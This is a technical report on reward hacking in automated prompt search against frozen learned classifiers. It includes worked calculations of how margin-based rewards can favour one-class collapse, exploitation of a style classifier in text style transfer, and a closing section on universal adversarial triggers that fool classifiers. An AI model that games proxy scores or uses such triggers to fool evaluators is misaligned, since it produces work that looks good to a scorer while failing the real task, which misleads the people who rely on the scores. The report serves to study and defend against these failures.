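# Reward hacking in prompt search against learned classifiers

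## What prompt search is and where the learned classifier sits

Prompt search is the automatic search for the prompt wording that makes a language model score best on some measure, while the model's weights stay unchanged. Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A program tries thousands of short strings of words, attaches each one to a sample of labelled reviews, and keeps whatever raises the score. The string it ends up with makes the model answer "positive" to every review, so on a balanced sample half the answers are wrong. A score built from the model's probabilities may still have risen, because near-certainty on the positive reviews can add more than the negative reviews take away. Citing earlier work on adversarial prompts, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) warned in *RLPROMPT* that a search rewarded with the probability of the correct label may find prompts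 that cause this one-class collapse, pushing one class to very high probability whatever the input. They shaped their reward to prevent it.

The task model performs the task and is frozen, meaning that the search does not update it. A language model outputs probabilities for words, not classes, so the designer picks a word, called a verbalizer, to represent each class, such as "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. The search maximises the proxy score, which stands in for task quality but can diverge from it. Reward hacking is raising the proxy score by exploiting its errors while task quality stays flat or falls.

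Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, write the general problem in a form close to this:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[f(M(p \oplus x))\right]$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $x$ an input from the evaluation set $D$, $p \oplus x$ the two joined together, $M$ the task model and $f$ the score. Trying every prompt is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ prompts of five tokens. Practical methods try some candidates, score them with $f$, and move towards those that scored well. The search's information about success comes through $f$. When $f$ contains a learned classifier that is also frozen, the classifier's errors stay the same throughout the search, and a long search has many chances to encounter them.

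### One search loop, step by step

RLPrompt, Deng and colleagues' system, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A small language model, distilGPT-2, writes the prompts. Its 82 million parameters are frozen, and training changes only a small network inserted just before its output layer. That network has 3.1 million parameters, 3.8% as many as distilGPT-2.

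For a classification task, the prompt writer receives the single placeholder word "classification" and generates a prompt with a fixed length of two or five tokens, each conditioned on the ones before it. It samples each token at random from the 256 to which it currently assigns the highest probability, so the same network produces many different prompts. Each training step produces a batch of 16 prompts.

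Each prompt then goes to the task model, which in the main experiments was RoBERTa-large, a model trained to fill in missing words. The program puts the review, the prompt and a blank in a row, and reads off the probability of each verbalizer in the blank. The reward depends on the difference between the probability of the correct verbalizer, given the review's known label, and the highest probability among the others, with a larger multiplier when the difference is positive. The program averages the result over all the training examples, of which there are 16 per class, or 32 reviews for a two-way sentiment task.

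The raw reward varies widely from prompt to prompt, so Deng and colleagues standardise it by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. The result measures how much better or worse a prompt did than the others in its batch. The learning algorithm, soft Q-learning, uses this score to adjust the inserted network so that the tokens of high-scoring prompts become more likely. This update needs gradients from distilGPT-2 but none from the task model, which could be accessible only through a commercial interface that returns just probabilities.

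This repeats for 6,000 steps with two-token prompts and 12,000 with five-token prompts. At 16 prompts a step, that makes 96,000 and 192,000 trials, all scored on the same 32 reviews in the two-class case. Every ten steps, the program measures performance on a validation set of the same size. At the end, the designers discard the trained network and keep the three prompts with the best validation accuracy for the final test. Selecting by accuracy matters for the opening example because a prompt that always yields "positive" gets 50% on a balanced validation set, however confident the model is.

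### Other ways to search

*A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompt search methods into reinforcement learning, gradient-based optimisation, evolutionary search and rewriting by a language model. The methods differ mainly in how they generate the next candidate prompt.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) edits a prompt one token at a time. It uses gradients to estimate, to first order, how the log-probability of the correct label would change if each word in the vocabulary replaced the current token. It then runs the task model on the most promising replacements and keeps the best. The procedure adapts one that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019 for finding adversarial triggers, which are phrases that cause a model to make errors on any input they precede. The same method can therefore be used to improve a classifier or to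 make it fail, depending on the score being maximized.

Edit-and-select methods need no gradients. *GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) starts from an instruction written for people and deletes, swaps or paraphrases phrases at random, or puts deleted ones back. It scores each variant on 100 labelled examples, and the best variant replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The score is balanced accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 100, plus ten times the entropy of the predicted labels, which is zero when every prediction is the same and largest when predictions are spread evenly. On a two-class task, a prompt that always gives "positive" scores 50, and one that produces an even split by guessing scores about 57 (using natural logarithms). The entropy term therefore steers the search away from constant answers, but it rewards varied predictions whether or not they are correct.

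More recent systems have a language model rewrite the prompt. In the simplest case that Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues describe in *TextGrad* (2024), one call produces an answer and a second evaluates it. The system then uses the evaluation to write criticism of the answer, and uses that criticism to write criticism of the prompt, which a last call revises. *TextGrad* calls these criticisms textual gradients, by analogy with the numerical corrections used in training neural networks. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the analogy.

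GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines rewriting with an evolving pool of prompts. It runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks, then gives a language model the prompt, a record of the run, the score and any written feedback from the evaluator. The language model proposes a new wording, which enters the pool only if it scores better than its parent on that batch. GEPA draws each new parent from the prompts that do best on at least one task in a held-out set, so that no single prompt dominates the search.

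An important difference between these methods for reward hacking is how much information the search receives about the scorer. RLPrompt receives one number per prompt, so it can find a scorer's weak spots only by trial and error. TextGrad and GEPA can pass the evaluator's comments to the model that rewrites the prompt. If the evaluator is a language model that rewards certain phrases, its comments may mention them, and the rewriting model can put them into the prompt at the next step.

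Automated red teaming also searches over prompts, looking for ones that make a model misbehave, and uses a classifier to score the model's outputs for harm.

### Prompted classifiers and scoring classifiers

In the sentiment example, the task model is itself the classifier. The prompt and the verbalizers turn a general language model into a prompted classifier, and known labels determine whether its answers are right. The reward may still summarize those answers poorly, as it does when high confidence in one class offsets failure on the other. But because the labels are known, counting the correct answers in each class reveals one-class collapse, which shows up as 100% accuracy on one class and 0% on the other.

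A scoring classifier is a separate model that scores the task model's output without a correct answer to compare it against. Deng and colleagues also use one for text style transfer. Their task model, a version of GPT-2, has to rewrite a sentence such as "The food is disgusting" as a positive one while keeping the subject matter. The reward is the sum of a style term and a content term. The style term is the probability of the target sentiment according to a classifier that they built on BERT, another pretrained language model, and trained on reviews. The content term measures how well the words of the input and output match, using the internal representations of RoBERTa-large.

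Counting answers by class does not help here, because every output is supposed to be classified as positive. The classifier can label them all positive even when the task model has dropped the original sentence and strung cheerful words together. The same experiments used best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Even with no instruction in the prompt, the outputs selected with n = 32 scored 94.8 out of 100 for style, but only 37.4 for keeping the content. The content term is meant to penalise such outputs, but it also comes from a learned model and has errors of its own.

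Reward models (trained to predict which outputs people prefer) and judges (language models asked to score or compare outputs) occupy the same position as the style classifier. Ramnath and colleagues list reward-model scores and language-model feedback, along with accuracy, among the standard signals for prompt search. The usual weak point of a prompted classifier is the formula that turns probabilities into a reward, or the small sample of labels. A scoring classifier is usually weakest when judging text unlike anything in its training data, and finding such an error requires a separate assessment of the text.

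### What counts as reward hacking

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting an imperfect reward model to get high proxy reward without meeting the true objective. To make this testable, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes $\hat{J}$ for the average proxy score and $J$ for the average true reward, and treats a search step that raises $\hat{J}$ and lowers $J$ as the characteristic event. He considers this too narrow a definition, since an exploit can also raise the proxy score without changing quality, or be present before the search begins. The evidence to look for is therefore a proxy score that rises while an independent measure of the task does not, with both measured on the starting and final prompts.

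The independent measure is hard to obtain. $J$ is an ideal, so in practice people use separately written tests, a panel of expert readers, or another model. Each of these counts as an independent evaluator only if the search never optimised it and it does not share the proxy's errors. A second style classifier of the same design, trained on the same reviews, may well fail on the same sentences.

A proxy can be inaccurate without leading to hacking. If a scorer adds the same constant to every output's true score, all its scores are wrong but its ranking is perfect, so picking the top-scoring output does no harm. A large change in behaviour does not imply hacking either. The usual measure of this change is KL divergence, which here measures how far the probability distribution of outputs under the new prompt is from the distribution under the old one. Wahi points out that a small change can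 be enough to favour an exploit close to the starting behaviour, while a large one may lead to outputs that the scorer rates accurately.

Overfitting is a different failure from reward hacking, and testing on fresh examples exposes it. A search that has overfitted has found something that holds for its few examples but not in general, so the same measure drops on new ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a clear example, in which the prompt being tuned was the judge's own. The judge exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories. When a search hacks a scoring classifier, the score may not drop on fresh outputs, because the same classifier scores them and makes the same mistake.

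Some cases are harder to place. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) examined prompts meant to draw facts out of BERT, such as the post a person held. One AutoPrompt prompt, made of the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test set. For six kinds of fact, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by filtering out prompts containing proper nouns or correct answers, but the filter was not enough.

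So this was one-class collapse in an ordinary search with no adversary. It happened because some answers were far more common than others in the training facts. These answers were also common in the test facts, so a constant guess was often correct. Zhong and colleagues searched for prompts on a network with random weights, which contains no learned facts, and confirmed that prompts can pick up such regularities. On that network, their own method, which tunes numerical vectors in place of words, still got some answers right, most of them by producing the most common answer. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey, lists overfitting to the distribution of facts as one possible source of the gains from optimised prompts.

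Whether this counts as hacking depends on what the accuracy was meant to measure. It was a correct count of right answers but an inaccurate measure of what BERT knows, and the search raised it partly through that inaccuracy. RLPrompt's training sets have 16 examples of each class, so a prompt can't raise its accuracy on them by favoring a more common label.

A strange-looking prompt is not a sign of hacking either. The best sentiment prompt that Shin and colleagues found for RoBERTa reads "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, the model classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible handwritten prompt. Prasad and colleagues found that their edits sometimes made an instruction incoherent and still improved accuracy. Many of RLPrompt's results are also gibberish, yet they keep much of their effect when moved to a different language model, which would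 be surprising if they worked only through a quirk of the original model. In the labelled tasks, the answers on held-out examples are right, so the prompt works even if it reads as nonsense. Conversely, as Wahi notes, reading a prompt written in plain English does not reveal how the model will behave on every input.

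## Calculations: what probability, margin and scaled-margin rewards pay for

Deng and colleagues base their reward on the margin, or gap, which is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong.

An example in GEPA's *Confidence-Aware Prompt Optimization for LLM Classification* (2026) shows how a margin reward differs from one equal to the correct label's probability. A model classifying a sentence into one of six emotions gave 0.42 to surprise, 0.33 to joy, 0.16 to fear and almost nothing to anger. The margin is +0.09 if surprise is the correct label, −0.09 if joy is, and −0.42 if anger is. The probability reward would be 0.42 if surprise is correct and 0.33 if joy is, so a wrong answer would get nearly as much reward as a right one.

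The full reward multiplies the margin by a constant that depends on its sign. Choi, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable*, reused it with the same constants for their own prompt search, and write it in a form equivalent to this:

$$R = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 \cdot \text{Gap} & \text{if the prediction is wrong} \\ \lambda_2 \cdot \text{Gap} & \text{if it is correct} \end{cases} \qquad \lambda_1 = 180,\ \lambda_2 = 200$$

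This is a scaled positive gap, and its larger multiplier is meant to emphasise correct predictions. Neither paper calculates what reward a collapsed prompt would get, so the calculations below are this report's own and use invented prompts.

### Two classes

This example uses a balanced set of positive and negative reviews and assumes that the probabilities of the two verbalizers add up to 1. With Prompt A, the constant prompt, the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.99 on every review. With Prompt B, the hesitant prompt, the model classifies 70% of the reviews correctly, and it assigns the correct label a probability of 0.6 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. With Prompt C, the confident prompt, it classifies 80% correctly, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3.

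| | A: constant | B: hesitant | C: confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Mean probability of correct label | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Mean margin | 0 | −0.04 | +0.40 |
| Mean scaled reward | +9.8 | −4.4 | +81.6 |

The constant prompt has a margin of +0.98 on the positive reviews and −0.98 on the negative ones, so its average margin is zero. The multipliers turn these margins into +196 and −176.4, which average +9.8. The hesitant prompt has a margin of +0.2 on 70% of the reviews and −0.6 on the other 30%, so its scaled reward is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 108 = −4.4. The constant prompt scores higher than the hesitant one under all three rewards, even though it classifies only 50% of the reviews correctly and the hesitant one classifies 70% correctly.

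The plain margin cannot do better than the probability here, because with two classes the other label's probability is $1 - P$, and therefore

$$\text{Gap} = P - (1 - P) = 2P - 1$$

The mean margin is twice the mean probability minus 1, so both rewards rank prompts in the same order. If a collapsed prompt ranks above another prompt by mean probability, it also does so by mean margin.

The unequal multipliers make matters slightly worse. The scaled reward can be rewritten as

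$$R = 180 \cdot \text{Gap} + 20 \cdot \max(\text{Gap}, 0)$$

so it consists of the plain margin plus a bonus for positive margins, with no matching deduction for negative ones. The bonus adds 9.8 to the constant prompt's score and only 2.8 to the hesitant prompt's. In general, if two prompts have the same mean margin, the bonus goes mostly to the one whose margins are more extreme, and a collapsed prompt has the most extreme margins there are.

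A small change to the hesitant prompt isolates the effect of the bonus. If the prompt gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2 when it is wrong, its mean probability becomes 0.51 and its mean margin +0.02, so both simpler rewards rank it above the constant prompt. Its scaled reward is +6.4, still below the constant prompt's +9.8. Here, the multipliers meant to favour correct answers put the constant prompt ahead.

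How worrying is this? The most that any constant prompt can earn on two balanced classes is +10, and the confident prompt earns eight times that. The hesitant prompt loses because it is less sure when it is right (0.6) than when it is wrong (0.8 for the wrong label). If a prompt has accuracy $a$ and a margin of the same size $g$ whether it is right or wrong, its scaled reward is

$$g\,(200a - 180(1-a)) = g\,(380a - 180)$$

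At 70% accuracy this comes to $86g$, which exceeds the constant prompt's 9.8 when $g$ is above 0.114. The prompt therefore gets a higher reward than the constant prompt if the model gives its chosen label a probability above about 0.56, provided that the model is no more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

This makes collapse more of a danger at the start of a search than at the end. Some starting prompts perform poorly. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, Choi and colleagues list accuracies of 51.5% for a handwritten prompt and 50.4% for a written instruction. Among prompts like these, a constant prompt can easily have the highest reward. But in the same comparison, RLPrompt's final prompts reached between 82.2% and 94.7% on five two-class tasks, which no constant answer could do on balanced data. These prompts were selected by validation accuracy,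 so the results don't show how often the search passed through collapsed prompts.

### Three or more classes

With more classes, the margin does help. Suppose there are four balanced classes, and a prompt gives the same label a probability of 0.97 for every input and each of the others 0.01. Its mean probability for the correct label is (0.97 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.25. A prompt that gives every label 0.25 has the same mean, as does any other prompt that ignores its input, because the four probabilities add up to 1. The probability reward therefore cannot distinguish a confident collapse from an even guess.

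The margin clearly separates the collapsed prompt from the even guess. The collapsed prompt has a margin of +0.96 on a quarter of the inputs and −0.96 on the rest, for a mean of −0.48 and a scaled reward of −81.6. The even guess gets zero on both measures, so a search that encounters the two will move away from collapse.

The general rule follows in the same way. Suppose a collapsed prompt's chosen label leads each of the others by $m$, and there are $k$ balanced classes. The prompt is right on one input in $k$ and wrong on the rest, so it earns

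$$\frac{m\,(\lambda_2 - (k-1)\lambda_1)}{k}$$

If the other labels have unequal probabilities and $m$ is the lead over the closest of them, the errors cost more and the formula gives an upper limit. For a complete collapse, with $m = 1$, the values are:

| Classes | Mean probability | Mean margin | Mean scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | +10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −53.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −85 |
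| 10 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −142 |

With $k$ balanced classes, collapse earns a positive reward only if $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ is greater than $k - 1$. When $\lambda_2 = 200$ and $\lambda_1 = 180$, the ratio is 1.11, so this happens only with two classes. If a designer raised $\lambda_2$ to 720 to put more weight on correct answers, collapse would also earn a positive reward with four classes, at $+45m$.

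The reward for collapse also depends on class balance. If a share $q$ of the examples in a two-class task has the favoured label, collapse earns $m(200q - 180(1-q))$, which is positive once $q$ exceeds 47.4%. When 90% of the examples have that label, as might happen in a screen for rare events, the constant prompt earns up to +162, about twice what the confident prompt earned on balanced data. RLPrompt avoids this imbalance in training by using 16 examples per class.

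A prompt can also stop predicting one class while still predicting the others. Suppose a four-class prompt labels every article on three topics correctly and assigns every article on the fourth to one of those three, always giving its chosen label a probability of 0.97 and each other label 0.01. It is 75% accurate, and its average scaled-margin reward is +100.8. A second prompt is right on 85% of the articles in every topic, and gives its chosen label 0.625 and each other label 0.125. Its average reward is +71.5. Mean probability also ranks the first prompt higher, at 0.73 against 0.55. The scaled margin heavily penalises total collapse in this setting, but it still gives a higher reward to a prompt that never uses one of the labels.

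Milder versions of this appear before any search. GPT-4.1-mini was tested on AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, with the plain instruction that GEPA started from. It recognised 95.2% of the business articles but only 52.8% of the science and technology ones. It labelled many articles about technology companies as business. This gap is hard to see from the overall accuracy of 83.7%.

In tasks with many classes, the penalty for errors can let the search raise the score by making the model less sure of every answer. By the formula for equal margins, $g(380a - 180)$, a prompt with less than 47.4% accuracy earns a negative reward, which falls further as the model becomes more confident. In a ten-class task, a prompt with 40% accuracy is right four times as often as guessing but earns $-28g$, while a prompt that gives every label the same probability earns zero.

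Choi and colleagues report accuracies of 48.6% for RLPrompt and 49.5% for their own method on Yahoo topics, which has ten classes, compared with 59.7% for a method that tunes numerical vectors using gradients. They attribute the gap to the reward, which, unlike a gradient, does not directly reveal the correct label. The calculation suggests that the reward may also have favoured uncertain predictions for much of the search, although accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this.

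### A jump and a cap that the formula lacks

The piecewise reward approaches zero as the margin approaches zero from either side, and only its slope changes at the boundary, from 180 to 200. Deng and colleagues describe this reward as providing a "sparse, qualitative bonus" for desirable behaviour, such as reaching a certain accuracy on a certain class, and refer to a "large sudden increase", but the formula produces neither.

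When the margin on a review rises from −0.01 to +0.01, the answer changes from wrong to right and the reward goes from −1.8 to +2.0, a gain of 3.8. If the model already classifies a review correctly and the margin rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the answer stays the same but the reward increases by 20. The formula therefore gives about five times as much reward for added confidence in an already correct answer as for correcting a wrong one by a narrow margin.

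The reward keeps rising with the margin until the margin reaches 1. Choi and colleagues compare the reward to hinge loss, a standard measure of error for training classifiers, but the resemblance is only partial. Hinge loss falls to zero once the correct label leads by a set amount, so a larger lead brings no further benefit. That limit would have helped against collapse, because a collapsed prompt offsets its errors on one class with excess confidence on the other.

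### Other rewards, worked on the same prompts

The cap counts every margin above 0.2 as 0.2 and leaves negative margins unchanged. The constant prompt now gets (0.2 − 0.98)/2 = −0.39. The hesitant prompt's positive margins were exactly 0.2, so it stays at −0.04 and scores higher. Any cap from 0.2 to just below 0.90 gives the same order. The cap also reverses the effect of confidence on a constant answer, because beyond the cap more certainty only increases the penalty for errors.

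A capped margin can still favour a useless prompt. A prompt that gives both labels equal probability scores zero, which is higher than the hesitant prompt's −0.04. The cap removes the reward for false certainty, but a model that is often wrong still scores higher when its predictions are less certain.

Choi and colleagues mention a simpler option, a binary signal for whether the prediction is correct. Averaged over the examples, this is accuracy, which is 0.50 for the constant prompt and 0.70 for the hesitant prompt. But accuracy gives little guidance on which direction to search in. On 32 reviews it can take only 33 values, so many prompts tie. If all 16 prompts in a batch get half the reviews right, their equal rewards provide no signal for the search, even if some prompts were close to getting several more right.

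GEPA makes a similar case against binary scoring. A model that chooses "business" at 51%, with "science and technology" at 49%, gets the same credit as one that chooses it at 99%, although a slight rewording could flip the first answer. GEPA's alternative combines a real jump with a cap. A wrong answer scores 0. A correct answer with probability $p$ scores

$$0.3 + 0.7 \cdot \frac{p}{0.99}$$

up to a maximum of 1.0, which it reaches at $p = 0.99$. With two classes a correct answer must have a probability of more than 0.5, so crossing the boundary takes the score from 0 to at least 0.65.

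On the invented prompts, this gives 0.500 for the constant one and 0.507 for the hesitant one. The hesitant prompt ranks higher, as it should, but only by 0.007. If it gave its correct answers a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.6, its score would drop to 0.48, below the constant prompt's. Unlike the scaled positive gap, though, the jump guarantees that on two balanced classes any prompt more than about 77% accurate beats every constant prompt, however unsure it is. This is because a constant prompt can't score more than 0.5, while a prompt with accuracy $a$ scores at least $0.65a$.

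The guarantee does not cover the loss of a single class. On the four-topic example, the prompt that never uses one label scores 0.74, and the prompt that is 85% accurate on every topic scores 0.63. Replacing 0.3 with a number closer to 1 would put more weight on correctness, which would shrink the advantage of confidence and eventually reverse this order.

GEPA tested the confidence score against binary scoring on three datasets, with about ten rounds of rewriting for each. The confidence score gave higher accuracy on AG News (87.9% against 85.8%) and on a six-emotion task (60.2% against 58.4%), and both methods reached 93.15% on film reviews. On AG News, the share of science and technology articles that the model recognised rose from 52.8% to 81.8% with the confidence score, while the share of business articles it recognised fell from 95.2% to 82.2%. With binary scoring, these shares were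 65.6% and 91.2%. On the emotion task, the model recognised 50.5% of joyful texts with the confidence score and 65.5% with binary scoring.

The confidence-based score coincided with more even results on AG News and a loss on one class elsewhere. The evidence is limited because the numbers come from the project's own blog and from runs with a single random seed. The method also changed the written feedback. When the model gave a wrong label at least 99% probability, the rewriting model received a message that the prompt was actively misleading the model and needed explicit rules. GEPA attributes the rebalancing to this feedback, but the experiment cannot separate the feedback's effect from the score's.

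GEPA also warns that the cap has to suit the model. When GPT-4.1-mini was restricted to a list of categories, it tended to assign its answer a probability of 95% to 100%, even when it was wrong. A cap at 70% would then give almost every correct answer full marks, and the score would be little different from accuracy. Similarly, in the earlier calculations, if a model is almost equally sure of everything, its margins are all nearly the same size and the mean margin follows accuracy. The hesitant-prompt example describes a model whose confidence varies and whose correct answers are the uncertain ones.

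A direct way to protect every class is to add a bonus for the accuracy on the worst one. Suppose the reward is the scaled positive gap plus 50 times that accuracy. The constant prompt has zero accuracy on negative reviews, so it gets no bonus and stays at +9.8. If the hesitant prompt is 70% accurate on both classes, it gains 35 and reaches +30.6. If all its errors fall in one class, giving accuracies of 100% and 40%, it still reaches +15.6. In the four-topic example, the bonus raises the evenly accurate prompt from +71.5 to +114, above the +100.8 for the prompt that drops a topic.

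| Reward | A: constant | B: hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled positive gap | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Margin capped at 0.2 | −0.39 | −0.04 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| GEPA's confidence score | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Scaled positive gap + 50 × worst-class accuracy | +9.8 | +30.6 |

This bonus fits Deng and colleagues' description, "certain accuracy on certain class", better than their published formula does. Unlike the entropy term in GrIPS, it rewards varied answers only when they are also correct. But it is noisy. With 16 examples per class, accuracy moves in steps of 6.25 percentage points, and each step changes the reward by about 3 points if it occurs in the worst class. If the prompt's true accuracy on a class is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and taking the lowest of several such estimates tends to select whichever class had an unlucky sample.

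### What standardisation does to the multipliers

The standardised rewards on which RLPrompt trains are z-scores:

$$z_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of prompt $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its batch. Doubling every reward doubles both $R_i - \bar{R}$ and $s$, so the z-scores stay the same. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them either.

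The multipliers therefore matter only through their ratio. Dividing both by 200 gives 0.9 and 1 and leaves the search unchanged. After standardisation, multipliers of 180 and 200 make the slope for correct predictions only 11% steeper than for incorrect ones, despite the size of the numbers. With two classes, the plain margin is twice the probability minus 1, so the two rewards produce identical z-scores and replacing probability with margin does not change the search.

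With standardisation, the training signal from a collapsed prompt depends on the rest of the batch. If a batch contains the constant, hesitant and confident prompts, their rewards of +9.8, −4.4 and +81.6 become z-scores of −0.51, −0.89 and +1.40. The constant prompt is below average, so the search moves away from it. In a batch with one constant prompt and fifteen copies of the hesitant one, the constant prompt gets +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. These scores would be the same if the constant prompt led by only a hundredth of a point, because one higher value among sixteen otherwise equal ones always lies $\sqrt{15}$ standard deviations above the mean. Early in a search, when no prompt is good, standardisation can therefore turn a slight advantage for collapse into a strong training signal.

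Only a factor applied after standardisation changes the overall strength of that signal. Choi and colleagues give 5 as RLPrompt's reward scale for classification. In soft Q-learning, a larger scale makes the prompt writer favour tokens with higher expected reward more strongly, so it explores less.

The collapse calculation depends on the order of the steps. The results above assume a procedure that applies the multipliers to each example's raw margin, then averages over examples, and then standardises. This order fits the reward's definition of a correct prediction, which uses the sign of the raw margin on a single example. If a program standardised the mean margins first and then applied the multipliers of 180 and 200, a positive number would mean "better than the rest of the batch" instead of "correct", and the prompts would rank as they do under the plain margin. The constant prompt,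 with a mean margin of 0, would still beat the hesitant one at −0.04, but it would lose to the slightly improved version at +0.02. The multipliers would also act as a very large reward scale and leave little room for exploration.

A program could also standardise the rewards separately for each review and average the results. With only the constant and hesitant prompts in the batch, the constant one earns the higher reward on every positive review and the hesitant one on every negative review. Each receives +1 on half the reviews and −1 on the other half, so they tie. In a batch of two, this removes the reward for extreme confidence, but it also gives no credit for the hesitant prompt's higher accuracy.

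### If the label probabilities do not add up to 1

The two-class results depend on the assumption that the program rescales the verbalizers' probabilities to add up to 1. A model such as RoBERTa spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and "great" and "terrible" may get only a small part of it. OpenPrompt, a prompt-learning library from the THUNLP group at Tsinghua University, includes a rescaling step. Systems that restrict the model to a list of categories, like the one in GEPA's emotion example, get the same result automatically. Choi and colleagues' formula refers only to the probability of a label and doesn't specify whether it is rescaled. Deng and colleagues' public code has a separate folder for each task's reward function, and anyone reusing the code should check both the rescaling and the order of the steps there.

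Without rescaling, the case against the probability reward is much stronger. Suppose that a prompt classifies 90% of reviews correctly, and that on each review the chosen verbalizer gets a probability of 0.08, the other verbalizer 0.02, and all other words together 0.90. The mean probability of the correct label is then only 0.074. The constant prompt, which puts 0.99 on "great" every time, still has a mean of 0.50. A search that maximises this reward would choose the useless constant prompt over the accurate one, because its reward is nearly seven times as high.

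The plain margin corrects this, even with two classes, because the relation $\text{Gap} = 2P - 1$ no longer holds. The accurate prompt's mean margin is +0.048, and the constant prompt's is zero. The multipliers undo this correction, giving the accurate prompt a scaled reward of 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 10.8 = +9.72, just under the constant prompt's +9.8. If the verbalizer probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1, the accurate prompt's would be 0.8 and 0.2, and its scaled reward would be +97.2.

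So Deng and colleagues' argument for a margin is sound for raw probabilities, though the unequal multipliers weaken it there too. With three or more balanced classes, a collapsed prompt has a negative reward with or without rescaling. Without rescaling, however, the reward for an accurate prompt is small if the model gives most of its probability to words other than the verbalizers, so the search has a reason to make the verbalizers more likely in general. Choi and colleagues list "thoroughly Absolutely downright Absolutely" as part of a prompt that RLPrompt found for restaurant and business reviews, and a strong adjective is a natural next word after that. Such words would raise a reward based on raw probabilities, but they might also increase the contrast between "great" and "terrible" after rescaling, so we can't tell from the prompt which version of the reward produced it.

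### When another model supplies the probability

These remedies transfer poorly to classifiers that score outputs. In sentiment transfer, every output should be positive, so there is no worst class whose accuracy could be rewarded with a bonus. If the style classifier has two classes, the margin is again $2P - 1$, and using it in place of $P$ changes only the weight of the style term relative to the content term.

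Capping the style score helps somewhat by limiting how much lost content it can offset. Deng and colleagues' best-of-n outputs score 94.8 for style and 37.4 for content, a total of 132.2. A hypothetical alternative with 60 for style and 70 for content would total 130 and rank lower. If style scores above 80 counted as 80, the totals would be 117.4 and 130, and the alternative would rank higher. But the cap relies on high style scores being at least roughly accurate. Text that the classifier wrongly rates at 94.8 still gets the full 80, and changing the formula doesn't correct the rating.

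## Adversarial tests: text that fools a frozen classifier

Several research groups have deliberately searched for text that a frozen classifier rates wrongly. A successful test proves that such text exists, and a comparison with random strings shows whether errors of that size are common or take a search to find. The test does not show that an ordinary prompt search would find them, because the attacker optimises for the error itself, sometimes using the classifier's gradients, while a prompt search favours an error only where it raises the proxy score.

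### Universal triggers

Deng and colleagues cite two tests of this kind as grounds for their worry about collapsed prompts. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for triggers, short strings that push a model towards one chosen answer on any input they accompany. One target was a recurrent neural network, a type of model older than today's language models, which classified film reviews as positive or negative with 86.4% accuracy. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. Placing three unrelated words before every positive review still cut accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another three cut accuracy on the negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. On the positive reviews, a single word reduced accuracy to 46%, and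 ten words reduced it to 13%.

The drops were larger in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When Wallace and colleagues put "nobody" before second sentences that did follow, accuracy fell from about 90% to 0.5% or less in three models, one of which they had not used in the search. This happened because "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. Attacks on genuine contradictions lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models answer "follows" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed string can't add shared words to every pair.

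The three words that cut accuracy on positive reviews to 29.1% came from a search that used only those reviews and rewarded wrong answers. With these words, accuracy on a balanced set can't exceed 64.6% even if the classifier gets every negative review right, so a search that counts correct answers on such a set would reject the words. A reward built from probabilities gives less protection against this kind of text, as it does against collapsed prompts.

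Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, applied the test to prompted classifiers built on RoBERTa-large, the task model in RLPrompt's main experiments. Unlike Deng and colleagues, they first fine-tuned all the weights, using 16 labelled examples per class for most tasks. They searched for triggers on the pretrained model with Wikipedia text, without using the fine-tuned classifiers.

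Across six tasks, five-token triggers turned 49.9% of the previously correct answers into wrong ones, compared with an average of about 18% for random words. The rates were 62.6% and 43.7% on two sets of film reviews and 43.9% on news topics, where the classifiers had been 85% to 87% accurate. These rates overstate the effect of any one fixed prompt, because Xu and colleagues counted an answer as flipped if any of three triggers flipped it. The results varied widely with the template, the fixed wording around the input. Triggers flipped fewer answers with handwritten templates than with templates that contained only the text and the blank.

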